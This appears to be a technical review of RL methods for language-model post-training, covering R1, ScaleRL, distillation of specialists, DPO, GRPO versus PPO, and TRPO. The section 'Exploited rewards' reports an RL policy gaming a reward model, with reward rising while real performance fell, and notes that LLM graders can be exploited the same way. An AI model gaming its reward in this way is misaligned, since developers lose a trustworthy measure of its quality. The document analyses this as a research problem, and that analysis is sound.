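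R1-Zero's gain was also large. It improved by 62 points on AIME, a difference clear without repeated runs, whereas PPO had led DPO by only 0.7 points on average in Ai2's 2024 comparison. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because R1-Zero's gain is over a model with no post-training and DeepSeek didn't report what DPO would have achieved from the same start. In Olmo 3, DPO alone did about as well as a short RL run. R1 established that RL on checkable tasks could keep improving a model for thousands of steps. OpenAI had published a chart in September 2024 in which o1's AIME accuracy rose with training compute, but the chart didn't give other developers enough information to reproduce the result.

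The leading laboratories also seem to have responded to the size of the gains. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI focused on post-training because extra compute brought better returns there. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models to post-training and RL on a single base model, GPT-4o. Both explanations are judgements by outside analysts.

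Better pretrained models also helped. Guo and colleagues note that their base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it could already produce some correct solutions for RL to reinforce. In the Tsinghua experiments with 2023 models, PPO had produced no gain at 7 billion parameters.

The size of the gain probably explains most of the timing, since it was the only one of the three proposed causes that was new in January 2025. The gain depended on a strong base model and on rewards that stay reliable over thousands of steps. Libraries mattered more for how quickly smaller groups could follow. Lock-in to DPO could also explain such a sudden switch, but the benefit of RL had grown since 2023, so teams that chose DPO then may have been right at the time.

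### What raises the ceiling

After R1, other developers had a working recipe but little idea which parts of it mattered. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They tested each design choice in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and fitted the S-shaped curve from the first section, which separates a method's ceiling from how efficiently it reaches it. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL.

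| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| CISPO or GSPO loss instead of DAPO's clipped loss | much higher ceiling |
| 32-bit precision in the model's last layer | ceiling up from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Larger batches | higher ceiling, slower start |
| Longer answers | higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger model | much higher ceiling |
| Generating answers without pausing for updates | similar ceiling, reached sooner |
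| Different ways of normalising advantages | little difference |
| More answers per question, fewer questions | little difference |

DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, keeps PPO's clipping but sets the upper and lower limits separately. CISPO instead caps each token's weight in the loss, so a useful but rare token still contributes to the gradient even if its probability has doubled since it was sampled. Clipping would remove that token's contribution.

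The precision problem is an engineering issue. The program that generates the answers and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, so the ratio ρ in the loss is wrong even before training has changed the model, much as it was with the dropout error in early PPO implementations. Computing the last layer more precisely in both programs reduces the mismatch. A team unaware of this could easily have mistaken 0.52 for the performance ceiling of RL itself.

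These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues started from the finished ScaleRL recipe and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, most versions reached about the same ceiling. Even going back to DAPO's loss mainly made training less efficient. The precision fix made little difference for the 8B model but still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. Several of these choices seem to protect against the same instabilities, so removing any one of them does little harm.

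#### Early leaders that finished lower

Small batches and short answers looked better at the start of training, but large batches and long answers overtook them as compute grew. A team with little compute would favour small batches and short answers.

With small batches, scores on held-out questions from the training set kept rising, but scores on other benchmarks stopped improving early. The fitted curve doesn't capture this additional drawback.

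#### How well early fits predicted long runs

For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the measured scores followed it closely. They had to complete half the run to make this forecast, which covered only a doubling of compute. The prediction also held for the larger mixture-of-experts model, which was a harder test because they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000, nearly three times as far.

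The method works only for stable recipes. Some of the tested choices made training unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, and a smooth curve can't predict a collapse. The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because scores are too erratic that early. Still, a laboratory that can run experiments of a few thousand GPU-hours each can now choose by estimated ceiling instead of early score, which reduces one advantage of methods that can be tested with little compute.

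### RL compute in late 2026

R1's RL runs used about 5% as many GPU-hours as its pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December, sets this beside two recent open models:

| Model | Released | Pretraining, GPU-hours | RL, GPU-hours | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
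| Beam | October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 170% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 400% |

The last ratio is rough, because Lambert had to guess how many GPUs the developer used for pretraining. GPU-hours also exaggerate RL's share of the computation, since chips do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text. Even so, the change in under two years is very large. Beam's RL run used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, and the policy made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Lambert says big runs generally use 10,000 or more GPUs for weeks.

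The only figures for the closed laboratories are estimates by the analysts at SemiAnalysis, who put post-training and RL at 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in the last quarter of 2026, up from 5% at the start of 2024. Pretraining falls from 67% to 7% over the same period. Lambert (2026) uses these figures in a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, to argue that RL now takes most of a leading laboratory's compute.

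Much of the growth comes from longer tasks. In one day of a production run at Microsoft, the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes, while the median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Many of the tasks now used also cannot be checked by a simple program. Lambert notes that RL now relies heavily on language models to grade such tasks, so the learned reward that R1 avoided in reasoning has partly come back.

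### Merging specialists by distillation

*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) explains that training one model on mathematics, code and other subjects in the same RL run can produce conflicting updates, while training on them one after another can make the result depend on the order. A popular solution in 2026 is to train a separate specialist for each subject and then merge the specialists into one model by multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced MOPD, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra use it with ten or more specialists. Lambert and Timbers list Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 among the 2026 models that did not use it.

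*Motif 3* (2026) describes a simple version with seven specialists as teachers. The model in training, called the student, starts from a general SFT model. It writes one answer to each prompt, and the system sends the answer to the teacher for that subject. The teacher writes nothing. It only computes how probable it would have found each token in the student's answer. The student then learns to reduce the average over tokens of

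log( π(token) / π_T(token) )

where π is the student's probability for the token, given everything before it, and π_T is the teacher's. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the log-ratio is 1.61 and training makes the token less probable. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the log-ratio is −0.47 and training makes it more probable.

The average of this quantity over the student's own answers is the KL divergence from student to teacher. The RLHF objective has the same form, with the optimal policy π_opt in place of the teacher, which in distillation is a specialist already trained with RL. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) similarly treats a specialist's reward as implicit in its probabilities, so adding the reward again during the merge would be largely redundant.

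#### Is it a new easy method?

On-policy distillation, which trains one model from others, is easier than RL. An RL reward is one number for an answer that may run to 10,000 tokens, while a teacher gives feedback on every token. Distillation also needs no value network, reward model or group of answers to each question. It takes 5 units of compute per token (one to generate the token, one for the teacher and three to update the student), compared with 10 for PPO and 4 for DPO by the same rough count. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* applies on-policy distillation to a model with only 0.3 billion parameters.

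Distillation still requires trained teachers, which usually learn by RL. Solar Open 2 needed twelve, each with 250 billion parameters and trained by SFT followed by large-scale RL. They didn't all fit in GPU memory at once, so the developers kept them in ordinary memory and swapped them in one at a time. Distillation therefore makes it easier to combine the results of RL, but doesn't replace RL. Part of its appeal, as Lambert and Timbers point out, is that separate teams can work on separate specialists at the same time.

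There are easier ways to merge specialists, and researchers are now comparing them much as they once compared DPO and PPO. In offline distillation, the teachers write answers beforehand and the student imitates the successful ones. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites evidence that this can recover most of the gain if the specialists have stayed close to the student. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a comparison in which tuned offline distillation matched MOPD and directly merging the specialists' parameters recovered most of the gains. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) computes the merged parameters from a formula, without gradient steps. On Olmo 3 7B, the merged model kept most of the gains from each of two specialists, one in mathematics and one in code.

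The case for fresh samples is stronger on long tasks. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) argues that recorded answers cover only situations the teacher encountered. A student that makes a mistake on the fifth of fifty steps may reach a situation that no recording covers. Sampling from the student solves this problem, but each sample then has to run in a live environment, which is also the resource-intensive part of RL.

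### What DPO still does

Developers still use DPO in 2026, mostly for open-ended chat, where no program can check the answer. Some use standard DPO. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-English models, reports that DPO after SFT improved instruction following in both languages. Others keep DPO's loss but train on newly generated answers.

Mistral AI, whose Mixtral had been the most prominent success of offline DPO, now uses online DPO. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the current policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate model estimates the probability that each is the better one. The loss weights the answers by these probabilities, and an answer that repeats itself endlessly loses automatically. Mistral found that this method matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO. It trains its reasoning models with GRPO first and online DPO afterwards, because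 models trained for reasoning are often worse at conversation. The online DPO stage brought large gains on chat benchmarks for the models with 14 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model made no significant gains on these benchmarks but did improve in Mistral's own human evaluations.

*Apertus 1.5* compares three methods applied to the same 8B model after SFT. The benchmarks test how well the model follows precise instructions, in one language or several.

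| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| RL | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| RL, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO matched RL on IFEval, even though a program can check the instructions in that benchmark, which should have given RL an advantage. Online DPO used only a language model's judgement of how well each answer served the request. Offline DPO did not improve on the benchmark. These results agree with the earlier experiments, in which training on answers newly sampled from the model mattered more than the choice of loss. They also suggest that the return to RL was partly a return to such sampling, which DPO can use as well.

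RL had shortened the 70B Apertus model's answers to 253 tokens on average. The DPO stage then brought the average back up to 495 and raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.9% to 59.4%, while the instruction-following scores changed by no more than a point. Some of that win rate may reflect judges' preference for longer answers.

### Exploited rewards

When Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek used RL to train against their helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. This over-optimisation happened even though, in preparing the reward model's data, the team had a language model judge each pair of answers four times, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. The reward model received only the final summary, not the reasoning, which may be one reason the reasoning could deteriorate without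 lowering the reward.

DeepSeek's remedy was to stop early, so R1's final stage used preference rewards for only 400 steps. On such tasks, the quality of the reward limits how much RL a developer can use, however much compute is available. Offline DPO over-optimises too, but an RL policy can keep exploiting new flaws in the reward for as long as the run lasts. Guo and colleagues call RL at scale on tasks without a reliable reward an open challenge, and the language models that now grade many RL tasks can be exploited in the same way. Monitoring models' written reasoning for misbehaviour takes additional compute, equal to about 20% of the monitored inference compute according to an OpenAI figure cited by Lambert.

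### Who can still take part

The return to RL makes open research harder. Lambert warns that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible, as pretraining was by early 2023, although he thinks enough funding and commitment could solve this. Khatri and colleagues also write that relying on large-scale experiments for progress sidelines most academics. Beam's RL run used almost 50 times as many GPU-hours as all of R1's post-training, on much faster chips. A university group with eight GPUs would need about three weeks to run even one of the shortest experiments behind ScaleRL, and nearly three months for one of the 16,000-GPU-hour runs.

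Such a group can run DPO properly from start to finish. It can still do RL on small models, but it can't easily find out whether its results hold at scale. If small batches and short answers do better early in training but worse later, a researcher restricted to short runs will tend to recommend the wrong settings, however careful the experiments are.

A group that wants a reasoning model without doing RL itself can use SFT, the simplest post-training method. Guo and colleagues used SFT alone to train six smaller open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. These models reasoned better than the instruction-tuned versions their original developers had released. Anyone with the examples can repeat this, provided that a larger laboratory has already done the RL and is willing to share its model's outputs.

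## GRPO and the removal of PPO's value network

GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train R1, is much easier to run than PPO because it has no value network. But the value network lets PPO distinguish good tokens from bad ones within an answer, so removing it might lower the performance ceiling. The choice resembles the earlier one between DPO and PPO, except that GRPO and PPO are both online RL methods.

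### Credit for single tokens

Let V_t be the value network's prediction, just before token t, of the reward still to come. If the reward arrives only at the end, the change δ_t = V_{t+1} − V_t measures how far token t improved or damaged the answer's prospects. (For the last token, the actual reward takes the place of the next prediction.) PPO turns these changes into advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

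A_t = δ_t + λ·δ_{t+1} + λ²·δ_{t+2} + …

λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, a token's advantage is the immediate change in the prediction. With λ = 1, the later predictions cancel out, so the advantage is the final reward minus V_t.

Suppose a model is halfway through an equation, and the value network gives it a 60% chance of a correct answer. The model then drops a minus sign, and the prediction falls to 10%. With λ = 0, PPO gives the faulty token an advantage of −0.5 and the sound steps before it an advantage of roughly zero. GRPO gives every token in the wrong answer the same negative advantage, including the sound steps. Those steps also appear in correct answers, so the penalties on them even out, but this takes more samples.

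*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the value network. The network takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train because it has to be accurate at every token while the reward model scores only the last one. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a value network with 32 billion parameters needs about 512 gigabytes, more than six H100s can hold.

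### The group average

For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, and an answer's advantage is

A = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose the policy writes four answers, and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage.

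GRPO gives a correct answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are correct. If only one answer out of 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87, and each of the 15 wrong answers gets −0.26. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

GRPO takes 6 units of compute per token by the same rough count that gave PPO 10, because it skips the value network's forward pass and update. If a program computes the reward and there is no KL penalty, PPO takes 8 units and GRPO takes 4 by the same count.

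Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, sampling 64 answers per question. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. GRPO beat a method that imitates the policy's own correct answers, but they report no PPO run. Their case for GRPO over PPO was therefore about ease, and it left open whether GRPO performs worse. GRPO did better when a reward model scored each reasoning step instead of only the whole answer, which suggests that finer credit is useful.

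### REINFORCE and the case for simplicity

In the same month, February 2024, *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) made a more general argument against PPO. The team, at the AI company Cohere, pointed out that PPO's designers had worked with agents that start from random behaviour, and that noisy updates can ruin the training of such agents. A language model after SFT already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the noise is less dangerous. The value network reduces noise but adds bias, since its predictions can be wrong, and Ahmadian and colleagues thought this a bad trade-off for language models.

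"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) proposed going back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. REINFORCE treats the whole answer as one action and multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the reward minus a baseline, such as the average of all rewards so far. A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples k answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other k − 1.

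For the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives advantages of 1 and −0.33. GRPO's advantages are 1.73 times as large, so both methods push the model in the same direction on a single question. But across questions, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO put relatively more weight than RLOO on very hard and very easy ones. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the main practical differences are where each method applies the KL penalty and whether it uses PPO's clipping.

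Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's answers beat the ones in the dataset.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
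| REINFORCE with a baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Value network, λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO outscored PPO in every comparison, by up to 32 points. Most of PPO's deficit seems to come from its settings rather than its value network. The fourth method in the table keeps the value network and still scores 20 points more than PPO on the Llama dialogues, and removing the network, as REINFORCE does, adds only three more. The setting responsible is probably λ, since reward fell steadily as the team lowered it from 1 to 0, while switching off clipping changed little.

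The PPO run on Llama also seems to have trained poorly, since its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and about 60 for RLOO. In a later benchmark, Spangher and colleagues also found that REINFORCE outperformed PPO, but they too tuned PPO only lightly. Both results are good evidence that the simple methods are easier to get right, but weaker evidence about how well PPO can perform.

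### Why PPO collapsed on long answers

PPO had even more trouble with reasoning models. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) used ordinary PPO to train Qwen2.5 32B, an open pretrained model. Early in training, its answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. It ended at 5.6% on AIME problems, while GRPO reached 35.8% with the same limit of about 8,000 tokens. They traced the failure to two common practices.

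Developers usually start the value network as a copy of the reward model, since both output a single number. But a reward model gives low scores to unfinished text, as Huang and colleagues had noticed. When it is used as a value network, its predictions start too low and rise over the course of the answer, whatever the policy writes. GAE counts each rise as progress, and earlier tokens accumulate more of this credit. This bias pushes the policy towards short answers, which leave no room for reasoning.

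The other habit is setting λ to 0.95, a value taken from robotics and Atari games. The final reward is then weighted at 0.6% for a token 100 places earlier, and at practically zero for a token 1,000 places earlier. For most of a long answer, the value network can learn only from its own predictions for later tokens, which are initially wrong.

Yuan and colleagues fixed each problem separately. They first froze the policy and trained the value network on the policy's answers and their actual rewards. Training it for 100 steps worked better than 50 or 150. They also set λ to 1 for training the value network and to a lower value for the policy's advantages. With both changes, PPO's AIME score rose from 5.6% to 41.9%, ahead of GRPO. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the modified PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%.

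The lead appeared only on AIME, however. GRPO scored slightly higher on a set of difficult science questions, at 49.4% against 48.8%, and the two methods were nearly level on programming problems. Most of the training data was mathematics, so these results may show only that neither method's gains carried over to other subjects.

The best evidence that assigning credit to individual tokens matters comes from varying the policy's λ. The repaired PPO scored 41.9% with λ = 0.99 but only 29.4%, less than GRPO, with λ = 1, where the value network supplies a baseline but no longer evaluates the steps that follow. Ahmadian and colleagues had found λ = 1 best, but their answers were a few dozen tokens long, and there is much more noise to remove over thousands of tokens.

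Still, λ = 1 does not always make PPO fail. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project from early 2025, ran PPO with a value network and used the actual final reward instead of GAE, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1. ByteDance later reported that it performed about as well as GRPO, but no better.

### DAPO and VAPO

ByteDance worked on both methods at once. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, kept GRPO's group average and improved the rest of the recipe, together with researchers at Tsinghua University. Their first GRPO run on Qwen2.5 32B scored 30% on AIME 2024, well below the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. They then made five changes, one after another:

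- They ignored answers cut off at the length limit, since the program had been marking sound but unfinished reasoning as wrong (36%).
- They raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. Under the old limit, a token with probability 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 per batch, so unusual ideas could hardly spread (38%).
- They added a penalty that grows gradually as an answer nears the limit (41%).
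- They gave every token equal weight. GRPO averages within each answer first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counted a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer (42%).
- They discarded questions that the model answered always right or always wrong, and kept sampling until the batch was full (50%).

None of these changes involves a value network, and together they were worth 20 points.

A month later, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combined the repaired value network with parts of DAPO in *VAPO* and reached 60.4% on the same base model. Three runs peaked between 60% and 61%, and none crashed. They also set λ = 1 − 1/(0.05·l), where l is the answer's length in tokens, so λ is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. They removed the parts one at a time to measure what each contributed.

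| Version of VAPO | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| complete | 60% |
| without several answers per question | 55% |
| without extra imitation of correct answers | 54% |
| without equal weight for every token | 53% |
| without the higher clipping limit | 46% |
| without length-dependent λ | 45% |
| without separate λ for the value network | 33% |
| without pretraining the value network | 11% |
| ordinary PPO | 5% |

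Yue and colleagues argue that a value network gives a higher ceiling once its training problems are solved. Their strongest evidence is VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO, but not all of that lead comes from the value network. VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, which DAPO does not. Without this imitation term, VAPO scores 54% and leads by only four points, which is little more than one problem on the 30-problem AIME 2024. Nobody ran DAPO with the imitation term, or VAPO with a group average in place of the value network. Either run would have largely settled how much the value network contributes.

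The table also shows how hard PPO is to get right. VAPO with everything except the pretraining of the value network scored 11%, while the first, untuned GRPO run scored 30%. For a team without ByteDance's experience, GRPO was the sensible choice in early 2025, regardless of its performance ceiling.

### Newer designs of 2026

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a value network but drops its most difficult task, judging an answer token by token. The paper found that a network trained to do this could distinguish right answers from wrong ones only near the end. SPPO's network instead makes one prediction per question, the chance that the policy will solve it. If the prediction is 0.25, a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25, the same ratio as in the GRPO example. But the policy has to write only one answer per question, because the network has learned to predict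 the success rate that GRPO estimates by sampling several.

On five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.1% with this method, 57.4% with GRPO, 57.0% with RLOO and 56.4% with ordinary PPO. The differences are small, but the new method reached its peak 5.9 times as fast as GRPO, which sampled eight answers per question. A value network with only 1.5 billion parameters worked just as well (58.6%) and needs less memory. The method doesn't assign credit to single tokens, so token-level credit can't explain these results. This evidence suggests that a value network is useful mainly because it reduces the number of samples needed, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's λ experiments. However, the starting models had already learned long reasoning from R1's outputs, so token-level credit may have had less to add.

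PPO and GRPO both clip updates according to the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the size of the change matters instead. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, though the probability has moved by only about 1 percentage point. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within the usual limit of 0.2, though the probability has moved by 19 points. The paper's method, DPPO, blocks further movement once the estimated difference between the old and new distributions passes a threshold. On AIME 2024, DPPO trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model more stably than GRPO did and reached higher scores.

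Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss and could be removed, but their policy hardly changed between sampling and updating. DAPO makes 16 updates on each batch of samples, so the policy can drift from the one that generated them, and VAPO lost 14 points without its adjusted clipping. A part of PPO that is unnecessary in short preference training can therefore be important in a long reasoning run.

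### A gap in ceilings or in tuning

*GRPO without the maths*, a practitioner's blog post from June 2026, describes how GRPO dominated for a little over a year before interest in PPO's advantages returned, because many laboratories now train agents on long tasks. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it gets a reward, so it is more important to identify which steps earned it, and each extra attempt takes a lot of compute.

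Lambert plays down the difference. In his textbook, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO are all policy-gradient methods, which make an action more probable in proportion to some estimate of how good it was. They differ mainly in that estimate and in how they limit each update. Lambert writes that many of them can be tuned to suit a given task, and that the data matter more than anything else. The scores on Qwen2.5 32B fit this view fairly well:

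| Training | Value network | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | yes | 5% |
| GRPO, first run by Yu and colleagues | no | 30% |
| GRPO, run by Yuan and colleagues | no | 39% |
| GRPO, run by DeepSeek | no | 47% |
| Repaired PPO | yes | 49% |
| DAPO | no | 50% |
| VAPO | yes | 60% |

The data and starting points differ somewhat between these runs, but scores vary much more within each family than between the best runs of each. Tuning changed the value-free methods' scores by 20 points and PPO's by 55, so a lead of four to ten points can't establish that their ceilings differ.

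The most systematic comparison is *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, November 2026), based on more than 1,200 training runs at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company. The runs covered simulated control tasks, mathematics and agents that work in a computer terminal. PPO generally performed better with small batches, but GRPO caught up as batches grew. It often outperformed PPO runs that relied heavily on the value network's predictions (a low λ), and matched those that relied on them lightly. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up. With a large compute budget, it could match PPO using less training compute.

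This pattern makes sense statistically, because the noise in GRPO's estimates averages out in a large batch, whereas a value network's bias does not. On the first section's curves, PPO with a good value network has a smaller C_mid on a limited budget, and the ceilings look about the same. Only 96 of the runs used language models, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds PPO Leads GRPO in Small-Batch Training as Gap Narrows* (2026), so the result is less certain for them than the total suggests. The result is also consistent with VAPO's lead being real. ByteDance trained on a large batch of 8,192 answers at a time, but GRPO may need a larger one to catch up on very long reasoning.

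If the Scale result holds, PPO's advantage over GRPO is greatest for teams that can generate only a few samples, even though PPO is harder to implement. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the easier method suits the smaller budget. These teams often have the least time to repair a value network, so GRPO's popularity among them would have more to do with engineering effort than with compute.

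Vinitsky (2026) argues in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* that such disputes also last partly because RL researchers have many benchmarks but no agreed way to rank algorithms from their scores. Each paper implies that its gains will carry over to some other problem, and he thinks tweaked versions of PPO remain in use after a decade because the field can't tell which alternatives have gains that do. ByteDance's repaired PPO, for example, led GRPO by ten points on AIME but had no lead on science questions.

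## From TRPO to PPO in deep reinforcement learning

PPO was the harder method in the debate over DPO, but it had become popular as the easier alternative to an older algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). Researchers compared PPO and TRPO mostly on simulated robots with small neural networks. These runs take so little compute that a team can repeat each one dozens of times, which is impractical for language-model developers.

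### How TRPO limits each update

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. The policy receives the positions and velocities of the robot's parts and chooses the torque at each joint, and the robot earns reward for moving forward. As in PPO, the program collects a batch of experience and estimates the advantage A_t of each action. With ρ again as the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, TRPO then solves

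maximise the average of ρ · A_t, subject to average KL( π_old ‖ π ) ≤ δ

The limit matters because the advantages describe situations the old policy reached. A policy that acts very differently soon reaches other situations, for which the batch contains little information.

Schulman and colleagues proved that the new policy's performance is at least the performance predicted from the batch, minus C times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. Here C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest possible advantage and γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is about 39,600. An update with a KL divergence of 0.01 would then need a predicted gain of 396 to be certain of helping, but the largest possible predicted gain is 100. Because the guarantee allows only tiny steps, they dropped it and limited the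 average KL divergence to 0.01.

A limit on KL divergence is different from a limit on how far the parameters move. Suppose the policy draws a torque from a bell curve, and an update shifts the curve's centre by 0.1. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.02. If it is 0.05, the same shift gives a KL divergence of 2, because the new policy almost never chooses the old torques. To take this into account, TRPO approximates the KL divergence by ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in the parameters and F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the policy's choices are to each parameter and pair of parameters. If g is the ordinary gradient, the best step is

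Δ = √( 2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g ) · F⁻¹g

F has a row and a column for every parameter. The small network that Schulman and colleagues used for Atari games had 33,500 parameters, so its F would have 1.1 billion entries. TRPO avoids building this matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates F⁻¹g from a few products of F with vectors. TRPO then shortens the step, if necessary, until the KL divergence is within the limit and the objective has improved.

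TRPO could also be called easy, because Schulman and colleagues reported that it needed little tuning. An older method that used a fixed penalty instead of TRPO's constraint never learned to hop or walk forward, even after they searched for its best step size.

### PPO's case for simplicity

John Schulman was also the lead author of the PPO paper two years later. He and his colleagues called TRPO relatively complicated and pointed out that it doesn't work with dropout or with a network that shares parameters between the policy and the value function. PPO replaces the constraint with clipping, so ordinary gradient steps are enough. They described the change to a basic policy-gradient program as "only few lines of code".

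On small networks, PPO mostly saved programming effort compared with TRPO. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) ran TRPO with ten matrix-vector products per update, each on a tenth of the batch, and PPO with ten passes over the whole batch. By a rough count, PPO's policy update therefore took more arithmetic. The balance may be different for language models, since *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) calls TRPO's second-order methods computationally prohibitive at scale.

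The PPO paper tested clipping against other ways of limiting the update on seven robot tasks, with three seeds each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, clipping averaged 0.82. The best KL penalty scored 0.74, and PPO with no limit scored −0.39. PPO also beat TRPO on almost every task. It was natural to conclude from these results that PPO's advantage came from clipping.

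### TRPO with PPO's additions

Engstrom and colleagues found nine other techniques in the standard PPO implementation, in OpenAI's Baselines library, that the library's TRPO implementation lacked. The PPO paper barely mentioned them. One divides the rewards by a running estimate of their spread. Others rescale the robot's observations, lower the learning rate during training, or start the networks from differently scaled random parameters. None of them depends on clipping, so a programmer can add nearly all of them to TRPO.

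The team did this, and also ran PPO without the additions. They trained at least 80 agents for each score.

| Method | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | no | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO | no | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO | yes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO | yes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping | yes | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

(The scores are total rewards. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and Humanoid is a full body with 17 controls.)

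In the published programs (the first and fourth rows), PPO leads TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. With the additions in both, PPO's lead shrinks to 242 points on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, and TRPO leads by 224 on Humanoid. The additions account for more than half of the original gap on every task, whether one adds them first or changes the algorithm first. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the additions matter more to the final reward than the choice between TRPO and PPO.

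The comparison slightly favours TRPO because the team searched for its best combination of additions and changed δ on a schedule during training, while PPO used the library's standard combination. This advantage probably doesn't explain all of TRPO's lead on Humanoid, because PPO without clipping had a similar search and reached only 831.

The last row also gives reason to doubt the clip's importance. PPO without clipping scored well below full PPO on Walker2d but about the same on Humanoid, and it beat the bare version with clipping on all three tasks. In the 2017 test, removing the clip had been disastrous. One likely reason for the difference is that that test kept the learning rate fixed. The rates that worked best without clipping were five to eight times lower than full PPO's, and small steps, like clipping, keep a policy from moving too far.

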